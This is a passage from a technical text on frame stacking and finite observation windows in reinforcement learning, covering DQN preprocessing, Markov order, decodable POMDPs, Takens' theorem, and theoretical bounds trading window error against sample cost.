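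According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025), the default settings are now a skip of four, a maximum over the last two frames and a stack of four. If the newest frame is number T, the stack is built from frames T, T − 4, T − 8 and T − 12, each merged with the frame before it. The oldest frame used is T − 13, so at 60 frames per second the stack spans about 0.22 seconds. Four consecutive frames without skipping would span only 0.05 seconds.

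DQN's stack of recent frames shows which way a ball is moving, but not what happened a second ago. DQN scored far below the human expert on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and Mnih and colleagues explain that these games require strategies that extend over long periods. The difficulty is not necessarily a lack of memory, because a player who sees the complete state may still have to plan far ahead.

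### Storing each frame once

Grossman and Plancher (2023) calculate in *Differentially Encoded Observation Spaces for Perceptive Reinforcement Learning* that an 84 × 84 grey image takes 7,056 bytes, so a stack of four takes 28 kB. DQN keeps its most recent experience, up to a million frames, in a replay memory and learns from random samples of it. A million stacks would take 28 GB, or 56 GB if each record also contained the next stack.

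Most of this is duplication, since every frame appears in four consecutive stacks. Grossman and Plancher store each frame once in a single array and give every state a list of four pointers into it. A million frames then take 7 GB, and the pointers, at four bytes each, take 16 MB. This reduces memory use almost k-fold. The pointers usually refer to four consecutive frames, but at the start of an episode several of them refer to the episode's first frame. A program that read the last four frames from the array instead would mix frames from two episodes at that point.

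Consecutive frames are also very similar, so Grossman and Plancher store every fourth frame in full and, for the three frames after it, only the pixels that differ from it. Together with the pointers, this reduced the memory for Atari games by a factor of up to 14.2 with no loss of information.

Older versions of Gymnasium returned stacks in a memory-saving form. Version 1.0 removed this feature and returns a full copy of every stack, so a designer using a large replay memory has to avoid storing duplicate observations in it.

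### What DQN's state leaves out

Mnih and colleagues define the state as the complete sequence of screens and actions since the game began, which is Markov because it contains the whole history. The network receives only a stack of the last four processed screens, without the actions, because histories of varying length are difficult to feed into a network. The theory of MDPs applies to the complete sequence, but the program's Bellman update uses the stack.

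Castro calls the complete sequence "purely a theoretical construct" and argues that researchers should treat Atari games as POMDPs, in which each frame is an observation, and skipping and stacking frames are ways of coping with what it omits. In Castro's experiments on five games, DQN's performance changed considerably with the number of frames it stacked or skipped, which Castro takes as a sign that the screens are not Markov states. The experiments alone are weak evidence for this, because a different skip also changes how often the agent can act, and a larger stack enlarges the network's input. But a single screen often doesn't show which way objects are moving, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the experiments.

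Other settings change the decision problem too. DQN replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, so a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 look the same to the agent. Castro found that ending the episode whenever the player loses a life makes a large difference to DQN's scores, and that this option is on by default in Stable-Baselines3 and off in Gymnasium. Two researchers who report results for four stacked frames may therefore have trained their agents on different problems.

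### When stacking loses nothing

The full stack Sₜ, which includes the actions between the observations, is exactly a Markov state in two kinds of environment.

Suppose the process has order k, so that once the stack Sₜ and the action Aₜ are known, the rest of the history does not change the probabilities of the next observation and reward. To get the next stack, the program drops the oldest observation and action from Sₜ and appends Aₜ and Oₜ₊₁. Oₜ₊₁ is the only part of the new stack not already known from Sₜ and Aₜ, so the probabilities of the next stack and reward depend only on Sₜ and Aₜ, which is the Markov property. The Bellman equation therefore holds with stacks as states, and the best policy that uses stacks does as well as any policy that uses the full history. A longer stack also works, because it contains Sₜ.

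The other case is a POMDP that is decodable in k steps. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) defines this to mean that, for any sequence that can occur, some function φ recovers the exact hidden state from the last k observations and the actions between them. The learner does not need to know φ. The paper's motivating example is a robot with a camera, where one image shows the robot's position and the most recent few also reveal its velocity.

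The proof relies on the hidden state being Markov. Given the hidden state φ(Sₜ) and the action Aₜ, the environment's rules determine the probabilities of the next hidden state, and therefore of the next observation and reward, regardless of earlier events. So the process has order k at most, and the argument above applies.

Decodability guarantees more than a finite order does. An agent with a decodable stack can work out the hidden state, so it can do as well as an agent that sees that state. If the process only has order k, the agent can do as well as any other agent with the same history, which may not be very well. Suppose the environment flips a new coin at every step, hides it, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, while the agent's screen stays blank. The blank screen is a Markov state because nothing in the past helps predict the next coin. The agent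 gets an average reward of 0 per step, compared with 1 for an agent that can see the coin.

The tiger problem satisfies neither condition, because the agent cannot be certain where the tiger is, no matter how many unreliable reports it receives. In such environments, a stack can only approximate a Markov state, and the error depends on the stack's length.

### Velocity and acceleration from positions

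Stacked positions contain information about motion because differences between them do. Let xₜ be the position at step t, and measure time in steps. Two positions give a velocity, and three give an acceleration:

velocity = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

acceleration = (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) − (xₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₂) = xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂

An object moving at constant velocity will next be at 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, so two position readings are enough to predict its next position. If it has a constant but unknown acceleration, the prediction takes three readings, and the next position is 3xₜ − 3xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂. For example, positions of 0, 1 and 4 give 12 − 3 + 0 = 9. If the acceleration is the same in every episode, as it is for falling objects, the agent can learn it once and two readings are again enough. The designer does not have to program these formulas, because they are weighted sums of the readings, which a network can learn.

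They are also sensitive to noise. Suppose each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The errors do not cancel when the agent subtracts readings, and the larger the weights, the more they add up:

| Estimate | Weights on the readings, newest first | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 1, −1 | 1.4σ |
| Acceleration | 1, −2, 1 | 2.4σ |
| Next position at constant velocity | 2, −1 | 2.2σ |
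| Next position at constant acceleration | 3, −3, 1 | 4.4σ |

If the ball moves one metre per step and the noise in each position reading has a standard deviation of half a metre, the velocity calculated from two consecutive readings has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.7 metres per step. The agent gets the direction wrong 8 per cent of the time.

With four readings, the slope of the best-fit straight line has an error of only 0.22 and gives the wrong direction less than once in 100,000 cases. Spacing the readings out also reduces the error, which is a side benefit of skipping frames. Over four steps the ball moves four metres, while the error in the difference is still 0.7, so the error in the velocity falls to 0.18. But if the ball hits a wall after two steps and comes back, the two readings are the same and the ball appears to be at rest.

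Two noise-free readings determine the ball's motion completely. When the readings are noisy, each additional old reading improves the velocity estimate a little, so no window of fixed length is a Markov state.

Missing frames have a similar effect. Suau, He and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran tests on Atari games in which each frame is replaced by a black one with probability 0.5. A stack of four then has at least two visible frames 69 per cent of the time, and a stack of eight does 96 per cent of the time. Suau and colleagues consider stacking practical only when observations are fairly small and the relevant past is short.

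### Why actions belong in the stack

DQN stacks only screens, and Gymnasium's stacking code stacks only observations, so neither includes past actions. This can't work in some environments, such as the one with two identical-looking rooms, where the last action reveals which room the agent is in and no stack of observations does.

Efroni and colleagues use a similar environment, a combination lock. At each step one action is correct, and a single wrong action puts the agent in a bad state for the rest of the episode. The agent receives the reward only if it is still in the good state at the end. The observations give no information about the state, but the sequence of past actions determines it exactly.

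The same problem can arise when the observations are informative. Suppose the agent pushes a cart along a track, and at each step the cart first moves by its current velocity and then the push changes that velocity:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + Aₜ

The last two position readings are 4 and 5, so the cart's velocity was 1 before the last push. If that push was +1, the velocity is now 2 and the next reading will be 7. If it was −1, the velocity is now 0 and the next reading will be 5. Adding older readings would not reveal which push it was, because the push has not moved the cart yet. The stack (4, push, 5) is enough to predict the next reading exactly.

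Actions can also help resolve ambiguous observations. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained agents whose only input was their recent rewards and actions. In the simplest task, the agent moves a point along a line, and the reward grows as the point gets closer to a target. If the agent can tell from its rewards that the distance has fallen from 3 to 2, it still doesn't know which side the target is on. If it also knows that it just moved right, it can infer that the target is to its right.

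An agent with a fixed, deterministic policy could sometimes reconstruct its past actions from its past observations. But a learning agent's policy keeps changing, and DQN still chooses 10 per cent of its actions at random during training. Its replay memory therefore contains similar screens that followed different actions. DQN can probably leave past actions out of its input because most joystick movements have a visible effect within a few frames.

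Adding actions to the input barely enlarges it. An Atari joystick has 18 possible actions, so the three actions between four screens would add 54 on/off values to the 28,224 pixel values. But the actions also multiply the number of different stacks, which affects how much data the agent needs.

### Delays

If actions take effect only after a delay, the agent has to know which ones are still pending. Suppose a robot on a track moves one metre left or right per step, but each command takes effect two steps late. If the robot is at 5 metres, then whatever the agent does next, in two steps it will be at 7 if both pending commands are "right" and at 3 if both are "left". Past positions do not show the pending commands, because those commands have not moved the robot yet.

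The current position and the list of pending commands form a Markov state. At each step, the environment carries out the oldest pending command and the agent adds a new one to the end of the list. The next position depends only on the current position and the oldest command, and the next list depends only on the current list and the new command. More generally, if the environment would be Markov of order k without the delay, and actions take d steps to take effect, the agent needs the last k observations and the last k − 1 + d actions.

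The same solution works for late observations. If each observation arrives d steps late, the agent's input should contain the latest observation to arrive and the d actions the agent has chosen since the step it describes. Rewards that arrive on time may provide information about the states the agent has not yet seen, and if they do, the input should include them too.

Gymnasium has a function for testing agents that delays observations by a fixed number of steps. It returns only the old observation, so a designer has to add the actions taken since then separately. It doesn't support random delays, which are harder because, without time stamps on the observations, the agent cannot determine how many of its actions are still pending.

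Suau and colleagues used a traffic simulation in which the lights at a crossing switch six seconds after the agent decides to switch them. The agent observes the positions of cars near the crossing but not the lights, so without memory it cannot tell whether a switch is pending. The task also requires a much longer memory, because cars that leave the visible area on a loop road reappear 32 steps later.

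### Takens' theorem

In 1981, the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved a general result on how many readings are enough for systems that involve neither chance nor actions. If the state has D dimensions and the sensor reports a single number that varies smoothly with the state, then 2D + 1 successive readings typically determine the state, and therefore everything that follows.

The threshold of 2D + 1 comes from counting equations and unknowns. Two different D-dimensional states have 2D coordinates in total, and they produce identical stacks of K readings only if K equations hold. If K is at least 2D + 1, there are more equations than unknowns, so in a typical system no two different states produce the same stack.

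For example, let a point move around a circle at a fixed speed while the sensor reports only its horizontal position. The state has one dimension, the angle, so by the theorem three readings are enough. One reading is not, because every horizontal position except the two extremes occurs once on the upper half of the circle and once on the lower half. Two readings are enough here, since the second shows whether the point is moving left or right. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. The ball on its track has a position and a velocity, so D = 2 and the formula gives five readings, although two are enough.

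The word "typically" is needed because some systems are exceptions. If the point moves exactly half a turn between readings, its horizontal position alternates between a value and its negative, such as 0.6, −0.6, 0.6. No number of readings reveals whether the point started on the upper or the lower half. Similarly, an agent that looks only at even-numbered frames never sees the blinking object.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the state will be easy to recover. If the point moves only 0.01 radians per step, the top and the bottom of the circle both give a first reading of 0, followed by −0.01 from the top and +0.01 from the bottom. These opposite states produce almost identical stacks, and a little sensor noise makes them indistinguishable.

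Reinforcement learning involves actions and often chance, neither of which Takens' theorem covers. Byrd and colleagues use the theorem as a reason to expect that a history of rewards and actions can replace the state, not as a proof. They tested the idea on the task of moving a point towards a target in one to six dimensions, with the same history length throughout. The agent reached 98.7 per cent of the maximum reward in one dimension, 95.9 per cent in three, and 57.2 per cent in six. The number of readings in Takens' condition rises only from 3 to 13 over this range, but Byrd and colleagues expect the error in reconstructing the state to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Agents that saw the state directly stayed above 99 per cent in every case, so the loss came from having to infer the position from rewards.

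## Window length: approximation error against sample cost

In an environment with no finite order, such as the tiger problem, every window leaves out something that could matter. A longer window leaves out less but multiplies the number of inputs the agent has to learn about. Theorists have proved bounds on both effects. These bounds explain why short windows often lose little, but the sample sizes in them are enormous even for tiny problems.

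### Why the distant past loses its influence

In the tiger problem, suppose that earlier reports have made one agent 97 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and that the tiger is there in 97 per cent of such cases. A second agent has forgotten those reports and starts again from 50 per cent. Both agents then hear the same new reports, each correct 85 per cent of the time, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. On average, the gap between their probabilities shrinks as the reports accumulate:

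| New reports | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.01 |

Like an agent with a window, the second agent knows only the recent reports. After eight of them, not knowing the earlier ones makes almost no difference. The tendency of beliefs to converge in this way is called filter stability, because engineers call a procedure that keeps a belief up to date a filter.

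The two agents' beliefs converge only on average. If the first new report is "right", the first agent's belief drops to 85 per cent and the second's to 15 per cent, so the gap widens from 0.47 to 0.70. About 2 per cent of sequences of eight reports contain four of each kind, which cancel and leave the gap at 0.47.

Old observations can become less relevant in two ways. New observations can repeat what the old ones revealed and eventually outweigh them, as in the tiger problem. The hidden state can also change at random. If the tiger switched rooms at random every few steps, old reports would describe only where it used to be. When neither happens, beliefs need not converge. In a T-maze, for example, a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor, and nothing along the way repeats the sign or makes it obsolete.

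### Forgetting through random change

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, derived an explicit rate at which the loss from a finite window shrinks as the window grows. Their method needed a complete model of the environment, because the agent had to compute its belief and then find the most similar belief that a window could produce. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, removed this requirement. They proved that Q-learning converges when its input is a window of observations and actions. The values it learns are optimal for an imaginary agent that, just before the window began, knew only how often each hidden state occurs in the long run under the data-collecting policy. The loss therefore depends on how much this starting belief still affects the agent's belief at the end of the window.

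The proof requires the agent to visit every window and action repeatedly, and the learner to weight all visits equally. In an environment that alternates between two hidden states, a learner that updated only at odd-numbered steps would learn about only one of them.

Kara and Yüksel bound the loss using a measure of overlap. For two hidden states and the same action, the overlap is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities of reaching each one. It is 1 if both states lead to the same distribution and 0 if they have no possible next state in common. In a three-state example, the next-state probabilities are (0, 1/2, 1/2) from one state and (3/4, 0, 1/4) from another, so the overlap is 1/4.

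Let D be the smallest overlap between any two states under any action, and let E be the same measure for the observations that two states produce. At each step, the average gap between two beliefs shrinks at least by the factor

q = (1 − D) × (2 − E)

The first part is the effect of random change, which pulls beliefs together. The second part allows for an observation driving them apart, as the report of "right" did. If q is below 1, the loss from a window of length k is at most

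4c × q^(k−1) / (1 − γ)²

where c is the largest cost of a single step. The bound counts costs only from the point at which the first window is full.

In a machine-maintenance problem, Kara and Yüksel chose transitions with an overlap of 0.5 and a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, which gives a sensor overlap of 0.6, so q = 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. With their discount of 0.8, the bound is 100c × 0.7^(k−1), while total costs range from 0 to 5c. The bound is uninformative until the window reaches 10 observations, because for shorter windows it exceeds the whole range of costs. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 per cent of that range takes 23 observations, and with two actions and two observations there are about 35 trillion possible windows of that length.

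Windows can still work when q is above 1. In two other versions of the problem, q was above 1 and the loss still fell as the window grew. The tiger problem shows this more clearly. Listening never causes the tiger to move, so D = 0 and q = 1.7, but the beliefs in the table converge quickly. The value of q also rises as the sensor improves, because a more informative sensor has a smaller overlap. The formula captures forgetting through random change but not the benefit of informative observations.

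Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs*, extended the analysis in two ways. The first measures the gap between beliefs by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other, so confusing two positions a centimetre apart counts for much less than confusing opposite ends of a room. This helps when the hidden state is continuous, but for finite problems it gives the same factor as before. In their continuous example, where the state lies between 0 and 1, the bound is guaranteed to shrink with any sensor if the noise in each move has a standard deviation above about 0.8. That is so much noise that an agent starting at one end and not moving deliberately is only about twice as likely to land near its starting point as near the far end.

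Their second extension covers every sequence of observations and actions rather than their average. It requires every observation to be possible in every state and limits how much the probability of reaching a given state can depend on the starting point. Under either extension, the window needed for a loss of ε grows like log(1/ε), so each halving of the permitted loss adds a fixed number of observations. That number can be large. In two maintenance problems, Demirci and colleagues calculated factors of 0.98 and 0.96, which correspond to 34 and 17 more observations per halving.

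### Forgetting through informative observations

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, assumed that different beliefs predict noticeably different observations, without restricting how the hidden state changes. They argue that an assumption about observations is easier to satisfy because designers can often improve the sensors but cannot change the dynamics. The condition is that if two beliefs differ by d, the probabilities they give for the current observation must differ by at least ωd, for some fixed ω above 0. Both differences are sums of absolute differences between probabilities. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has ω = 1/2. Listening for the tiger has ω = 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

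Under this condition, suppose one agent has the correct belief and another starts with all S hidden states equally likely. After t steps, the average difference between their beliefs is at most

S × (1 − ω⁴)^t

For the tiger problem, the bound after eight reports is 0.22, or a gap of 0.11 in the probability that the tiger is on the left. This is loose, since the true average gap in the table is 0.014, but the bound proves that the influence of old observations falls geometrically even though the hidden state never changes. Earlier work under the same condition had proved only a slower, polynomial decline, which would have required windows that grow as a power of the episode's length.

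The result also bounds the time needed for planning, which is computing a good policy when the model is known. For an episode of H steps, the window has to grow only with log(SH/ε) to keep the loss below ε. Doubling the episode length adds a fixed number of steps to the window but roughly squares the number of complete histories. The total time, H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/ω⁴) for O observations, A actions and a constant C, is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Golowich and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do substantially better under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely believed conjecture that a standard problem in logic takes exponential time to solve.

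The condition has to cover beliefs, not only individual states. Suppose the hidden state consists of two bits, and each observation reveals one of them, chosen at random. Any two states produce different distributions of observations. But an agent that considers 00 and 11 equally likely expects the same observations as one that considers 01 and 10 equally likely. A single observation therefore gives no information about whether the bits match, so ω = 0. Several tests of the Markov property also failed on this exclusive-or pattern. Golowich and colleagues proved that if only pairs of states have to be distinguishable, planning is hard again under the same conjecture.

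The condition also fails whenever there are fewer observations than hidden states. It fails for the ball on its track, even though two readings determine the ball's state exactly. The bound therefore does not apply to the problems for which designers most often use stacking.

A sequel, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022), dropped the requirement that the model be known. Its algorithm learns a model that uses windows as states. To do so, it must reach every hidden state that matters without seeing which state it is in. It therefore looks for a small set of policies whose observation probabilities can be combined, with limited weights, to reproduce those of any other policy. Following these policies in turn explores all the reachable hidden states. The algorithm needs quasipolynomial computing time and experience.

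### The price of each extra observation

In the earlier example of 10 observations and 4 actions, each extra step multiplies the number of possible windows, O^k × A^(k−1), by 40. This growth would be a problem even if the window had no approximation error. Efroni and colleagues analysed how much experience an agent needs in that case, assuming that the environment is decodable in k steps, so that the stack is exactly a Markov state.

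An agent can treat each window as a separate state and run a standard MDP algorithm that explores systematically. Efroni and colleagues showed that it then finds a policy within ε of the best with a number of samples proportional to O^k A^k/ε², ignoring a power of the episode length and a logarithmic factor.

In general, no algorithm can avoid the A^k part. The lower bound uses a problem much like the combination lock, with roughly A^k possible sequences of actions. The recent actions determine the hidden state, but the agent can't use this information until it finds the right sequence, and failing with one sequence reveals nothing about the others.

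The reward is also noisy. If the right sequence is rewarded with probability 1/2 + ε and every other sequence with probability 1/2, the agent needs on the order of 1/ε² attempts per sequence to tell them apart, or about A^k/ε² in total. With 4 actions, a window of 10 and a success rate of 60 per cent for the right sequence, this is about 100 million episodes.

Efroni and colleagues conjecture that the number of samples need not also scale with O^k, but the question is still open. They describe an algorithm without the O^k factor, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the episode instead of the window, so it is attractive only when the two lengths are similar.

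Some algorithms need many more samples than the lower bound. Kara and Yüksel note that, with the learning rate in their convergence proof, the known bound on the number of samples Q-learning needs grows as (OA)^((k−1)/(1−γ)). With 10 possible observations, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, each observation added to the window multiplies that bound by 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶. Other learning rates give smaller bounds.

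### When there are too many observations to count

If the observations are images, O^k is astronomically large and a table of windows is useless. Efroni and colleagues therefore gave the learner a set of candidate value functions and let it search for a good one. Their algorithm, m-GOLF, repeats three steps:

1. Among the candidates that remain, choose the one that predicts the highest return from the start.
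2. Collect one episode for each step h of the task. Follow the chosen candidate's policy until k steps before h, then act at random.
3. Discard the candidates that violate the Bellman equation too badly on the data so far.

The number of samples is proportional to A^k × S × log(size of the candidate set)/ε², apart from factors that depend on the episode length. It does not depend on O, and squaring the number of candidates only doubles it.

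The A^k factor comes from the random actions in the second step. Analyses of such algorithms for MDPs depend on the Markov property, which fails when the policy uses a window. Even if the hidden state is known, the past still influences the future, because the next action also depends on earlier observations. To make the proof work, Efroni and colleagues construct an imaginary policy that chooses actions from the hidden state and current observation but produces the same distribution of windows. A real agent cannot follow this policy because it cannot see the hidden state. It can instead act at random for k steps, which matches any particular sequence of k actions with probability 1/A^k.

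The candidate set must contain the correct value function, and the learner also needs a second set that contains the Bellman update of every candidate. Much of the difficulty lies in meeting these requirements. If the designer knows nothing about the problem and includes every possible table of values, the logarithm of the set's size is proportional to the number of windows, and the sample cost again grows with O^k.

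### Both costs in one theorem

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, bound the approximation error and the amount of data together. Their algorithm is simple. The agent acts at random for T steps and counts how often each window and action led to each next observation. It then treats these frequencies as the model of an MDP whose states are windows, and solves the Bellman equation for that model. The analysis rests on two assumptions:

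- Under every action, each hidden state leads to every hidden state in one step with probability at least α.
- Each hidden state produces every observation with probability at least β.

Let ρ = Sαβ, where S is again the number of hidden states. This ρ measures how fast the past fades and has nothing to do with the ρ in the earlier bound on approximate states. With rewards between −1 and 1, the loss compared with the best history-dependent policy is, with high probability, at most

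3ε/(1 − γ)² + 4(1 − ρ)^(k−1)/(1 − γ)²

The first term is the error from limited data. To reach a given ε, the number of steps T has to grow as

(A/β)^(2k) / ε²

multiplied by smaller factors that include (k + 1)² and a logarithm. The second term is the error from the window. No amount of data reduces it, and the theorem does not allow ε to be smaller than 2(1 − ρ)^(k−1) either, so a more accurate result always requires a longer window. For a fixed window, halving ε costs only four times the data, as in an ordinary MDP. Earlier analyses of bootstrapping methods with windows had implied a factor of sixteen.

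Take 2 hidden states, 2 actions and 2 observations, with α = β = 0.4. Then ρ = 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32. Each extra observation multiplies the window error by 0.68 and the data by (2/0.4)² = 25:

| Window length k | Possible windows | Window error, relative to k = 1 | Data, relative to k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.68 | 25 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.46 | 625 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.31 | 15,625 |
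| 5 | 512 | 0.21 | 390,625 |

Halving the window error takes about 1.8 extra observations, which requires roughly 25^1.8, or 325, times the data. Halving the total error takes about 1,300 times the data, because ε has to halve as well. A designer who balances the two errors should add one observation each time the amount of data grows 54-fold, so the best window length grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

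With γ = 0.9, returns range from −10 to 10, so a bound on the loss is informative only if it is below 20. For an environment with two hidden states, the bound first falls below 20 with a window of 12 observations and about 4 × 10²⁵ steps of experience.

### How far the bounds are from the truth

The theorem gives amounts of data that are sufficient in the worst case under its assumptions, but this example needs far less. Whatever the agent does, the next hidden state has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, so each transition removes most of the information that past events could provide. A direct calculation shows that each extra observation in the window reduces the largest possible effect of earlier events on the belief at least fivefold, while the theorem allows for a reduction of only a third. With a window of 3, earlier events can change the probability of a hidden state by at most 0.008.

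The data requirement is probably too high as well. A particular window and action occur at least (β/A)^k of the time, and estimating a probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples. This suggests that the data need to grow as (A/β)^k, or by a factor of 5 per observation instead of 25. Jordan and Kamgarpour show that their dependence on ε is the best possible, but they don't claim this for k. If both corrections are right, an extra observation in this example requires five times the data and cuts the window error fivefold, instead of requiring 325 times the data to halve it. With a window of 3 and 100,000 steps, the agent would see every combination of window and action at least about 800 times.

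The proof also uses a stronger form of filter stability than the environment provides. Jordan and Kamgarpour define filter stability to mean that every observation brings any two beliefs closer together, which is not true even in *Probe*, their own test environment. *Probe* has two hidden states and switches between them 5 per cent of the time. The agent can probe, which reveals the state with high reliability, or take one of two other actions, which can earn rewards but reveal almost nothing. Suppose two histories lead to beliefs of 0.1 and 4.7 per cent that the environment is in the first state. If a probe then indicates that state, the beliefs rise to 68 and 80 per cent, so the gap more than doubles. The bound for a whole window still holds in *Probe*, because random switching reduces the influence of the past by at least a tenth per step over the whole window.

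For *Probe*, α = 0.05 and β = 0.025, so ρ is only 0.0025. According to the theorem, halving the window error would take 277 more observations. In simulations with windows of 1 to 5, the best achievable value rose with the window length, and the learned policies approached it once the agent had enough data. For short windows, the best policy is to probe once, act on the result for as long as it stays in the window, and then probe again, so a longer window lets the agent probe less often.

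### What the assumptions exclude

The two assumptions rule out most environments where designers use stacking. A ball cannot jump from one end of its track to the other in a single step, and a tiger that stays behind its door never changes state. Jordan and Kamgarpour note that every state only needs to be reachable within some fixed number of steps, which would allow the ball example if the ball's movements were random enough. But the requirement that every state can produce every observation still rules out any sensor whose readings can exclude a state.

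Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem never applies to a decodable environment with more than one hidden state, because no window can identify the hidden state with certainty if every state can follow every other and produce every observation. It therefore covers a separate set of problems from the theorem of Efroni and colleagues, which covers problems where the window error is zero and only the amount of data needed matters. In the problems Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem covers, the window error never disappears.

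The assumptions also become harder to satisfy as problems grow. With 10 observations, β is at most 0.1 because their probabilities add up to 1. Sα is at most 1 for the same reason, so ρ is at most 0.1. With 4 actions, each extra observation in the window multiplies the window error by at least 0.9 and the data by at least 1,600, so halving the error requires at least 10²¹ times as much data. The factor can be this low only if every observation is equally likely in every state, in which case the observations contain no information about the state.

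Neural networks do not necessarily need the full number of samples, partly because an agent does not need accurate estimates for every window. Suppose the ball's track has 100 positions and the ball moves one position per step. There are 10,000 possible pairs of readings, but only about 200 ever occur. If a theorem requires the same accuracy for every possible window, its sample requirement covers all 10,000. As it learns, an agent also concentrates on the windows that a good policy visits, which may be fewer still.

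The second reason is that a network can apply what it learns from one window to others. Two examples, such as 4, 5 → 6 and 6, 5 → 4, are enough to determine the weights that predict the ball's next position from its last two, and those weights then work for every window on the track. Efroni and colleagues' result for large observation spaces reflects this, since the number of samples it requires depends on the number of candidate functions and not on the number of windows.

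This saving is not guaranteed, because we usually can't tell in advance whether a network's functions suit the problem. It is impossible in some problems, such as the combination lock, where the failure of one sequence of actions doesn't indicate whether a similar sequence will fail. An agent using a network would have to try the sequences one by one, as it would with a table.

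## What longer windows do to trained agents

A stack of 16 observations contains the most recent four, so the best policy that uses 16 is at least as good as the best policy that uses four. If a trained agent does worse with the longer stack, the cause is its training, not the information it receives.

A trained agent can fall short for three reasons. Its window may leave out information it needs, it may have too little experience to learn how to use everything in the window, or its learning algorithm may be biased, so that it settles on the wrong policy however much experience it gets. If a longer window improves the score, the problem was usually missing information, and if it lowers the score, the problem is usually too little data or bias. If the score does not change, any of the three could be responsible. In the T-maze, for example, a longer window can leave the score unchanged because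 it still leaves out the sign at the start. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) shows that an agent whose window no longer reaches the sign earns about half as much as one that remembers it, whether the window is one step too short or fifty.

### Games and simulated robots

On Atari games, the natural comparison is one frame against the standard four. Even one frame contains some information about motion, because the usual pipeline merges each frame with the one before it. A fast ball then appears as a short smear or as two balls, which shows the line it is moving along but not the direction. The second frame in the stack supplies the direction. Learning from the extra frames is probably not much harder, since going from one frame to four adds only about 3,000 weights to the roughly 680,000 in the original DQN. Castro found that DQN's scores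 change considerably with the size of the stack, and this is therefore probably due more to the information in the frames than to the difficulty of learning from a larger input. Similarly, Mysore's CartPole agents recovered a perfect score from three stacked positions.

A longer window can also help an agent cope with noisy observations. Anjarlekar and colleagues trained agents on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a small grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. Moves always worked as intended, but with probability p the agent observed a random wrong square instead of its own position. Its input was the last k observation-action pairs. Reward rose consistently with k, and at p = 0.3 a window of three recovered much of the reward lost to noise.

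Away from the edges, the agent can estimate its current square from each old reading by adding the moves it has made since. One reading is right 70 per cent of the time. Among three readings, at least two are right 78 per cent of the time, and if the agent guesses among them when all three disagree, it raises its accuracy to about 84 per cent. The longer window helps because it supplies information the short one lacked, and the grid is small enough for the agent to learn to use it.

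Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, tried a wider range of windows. Their simulated robots pursue several objectives at once, and both the importance of each objective and a limit on cost drift over time. The agent receives only an unreliable report of these settings, so it has to infer them from recent rewards and costs. The table gives the hypervolume (higher is better), which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs between objectives the agent's solutions cover within the cost limit. The window here counts only past steps, so 0 means the agent has no history.

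| Past steps | HalfCheetah, 2 objectives (10⁶) | Ant, 4 objectives (10¹⁴) | HalfCheetah, 5 objectives (10¹⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.65 | 2.35 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 5.73 | 3.39 | 9.50 |
| 4 | 5.68 | 3.69 | 7.57 |
| 8 | 5.78 | 3.30 | 5.76 |
| 16 | 5.76 | 3.01 | 8.44 |

On the two harder tasks, every window that includes history does better than no history. On Ant, performance peaks at four steps and then declines. Average reward under drifting preferences follows the same pattern, rising from 7.3 without history to 8.6 with four steps and falling to 7.9 with sixteen.

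Hypervolume exaggerates these differences because it multiplies the objectives together. On Ant, it rises by 57 per cent from zero to four steps, but with four objectives, a 12 per cent improvement in each is enough to produce that gain. Bui and Huynh also report an average utility, which rises by 12 per cent over the same range and falls by 5 per cent from four steps to sixteen.

The decline is much less certain than the initial gain. The ablation gives one figure per setting with no measure of variation between runs. The five-objective results also fall and then rise, which a simple trade-off would not produce. In two other experiments in the paper, the full method scored 3.74 and 4.42 on the same Ant task, a gap as large as the one between windows of four and sixteen.

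Bui and Huynh attribute the decline to stale information. In their analysis, the error in the agent's estimate of the current preferences has two parts. One shrinks like 1/√L as the window length L grows, because the agent averages over more evidence. The other grows in proportion to L times the drift speed, because old evidence describes preferences that no longer apply. The best window length is therefore proportional to the drift speed to the power −2/3, so if preferences drift eight times more slowly, the best window is four times longer.

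Stale information explains a peak only if the agent gives old and new evidence similar weight. An agent that had learned to discount old steps would lose nothing by receiving them, so the problem is that the agent has not learned from its data what to ignore. The test also differs from plain stacking, because Bui and Huynh pass the window through a recurrent network that compresses it before the agent uses it.

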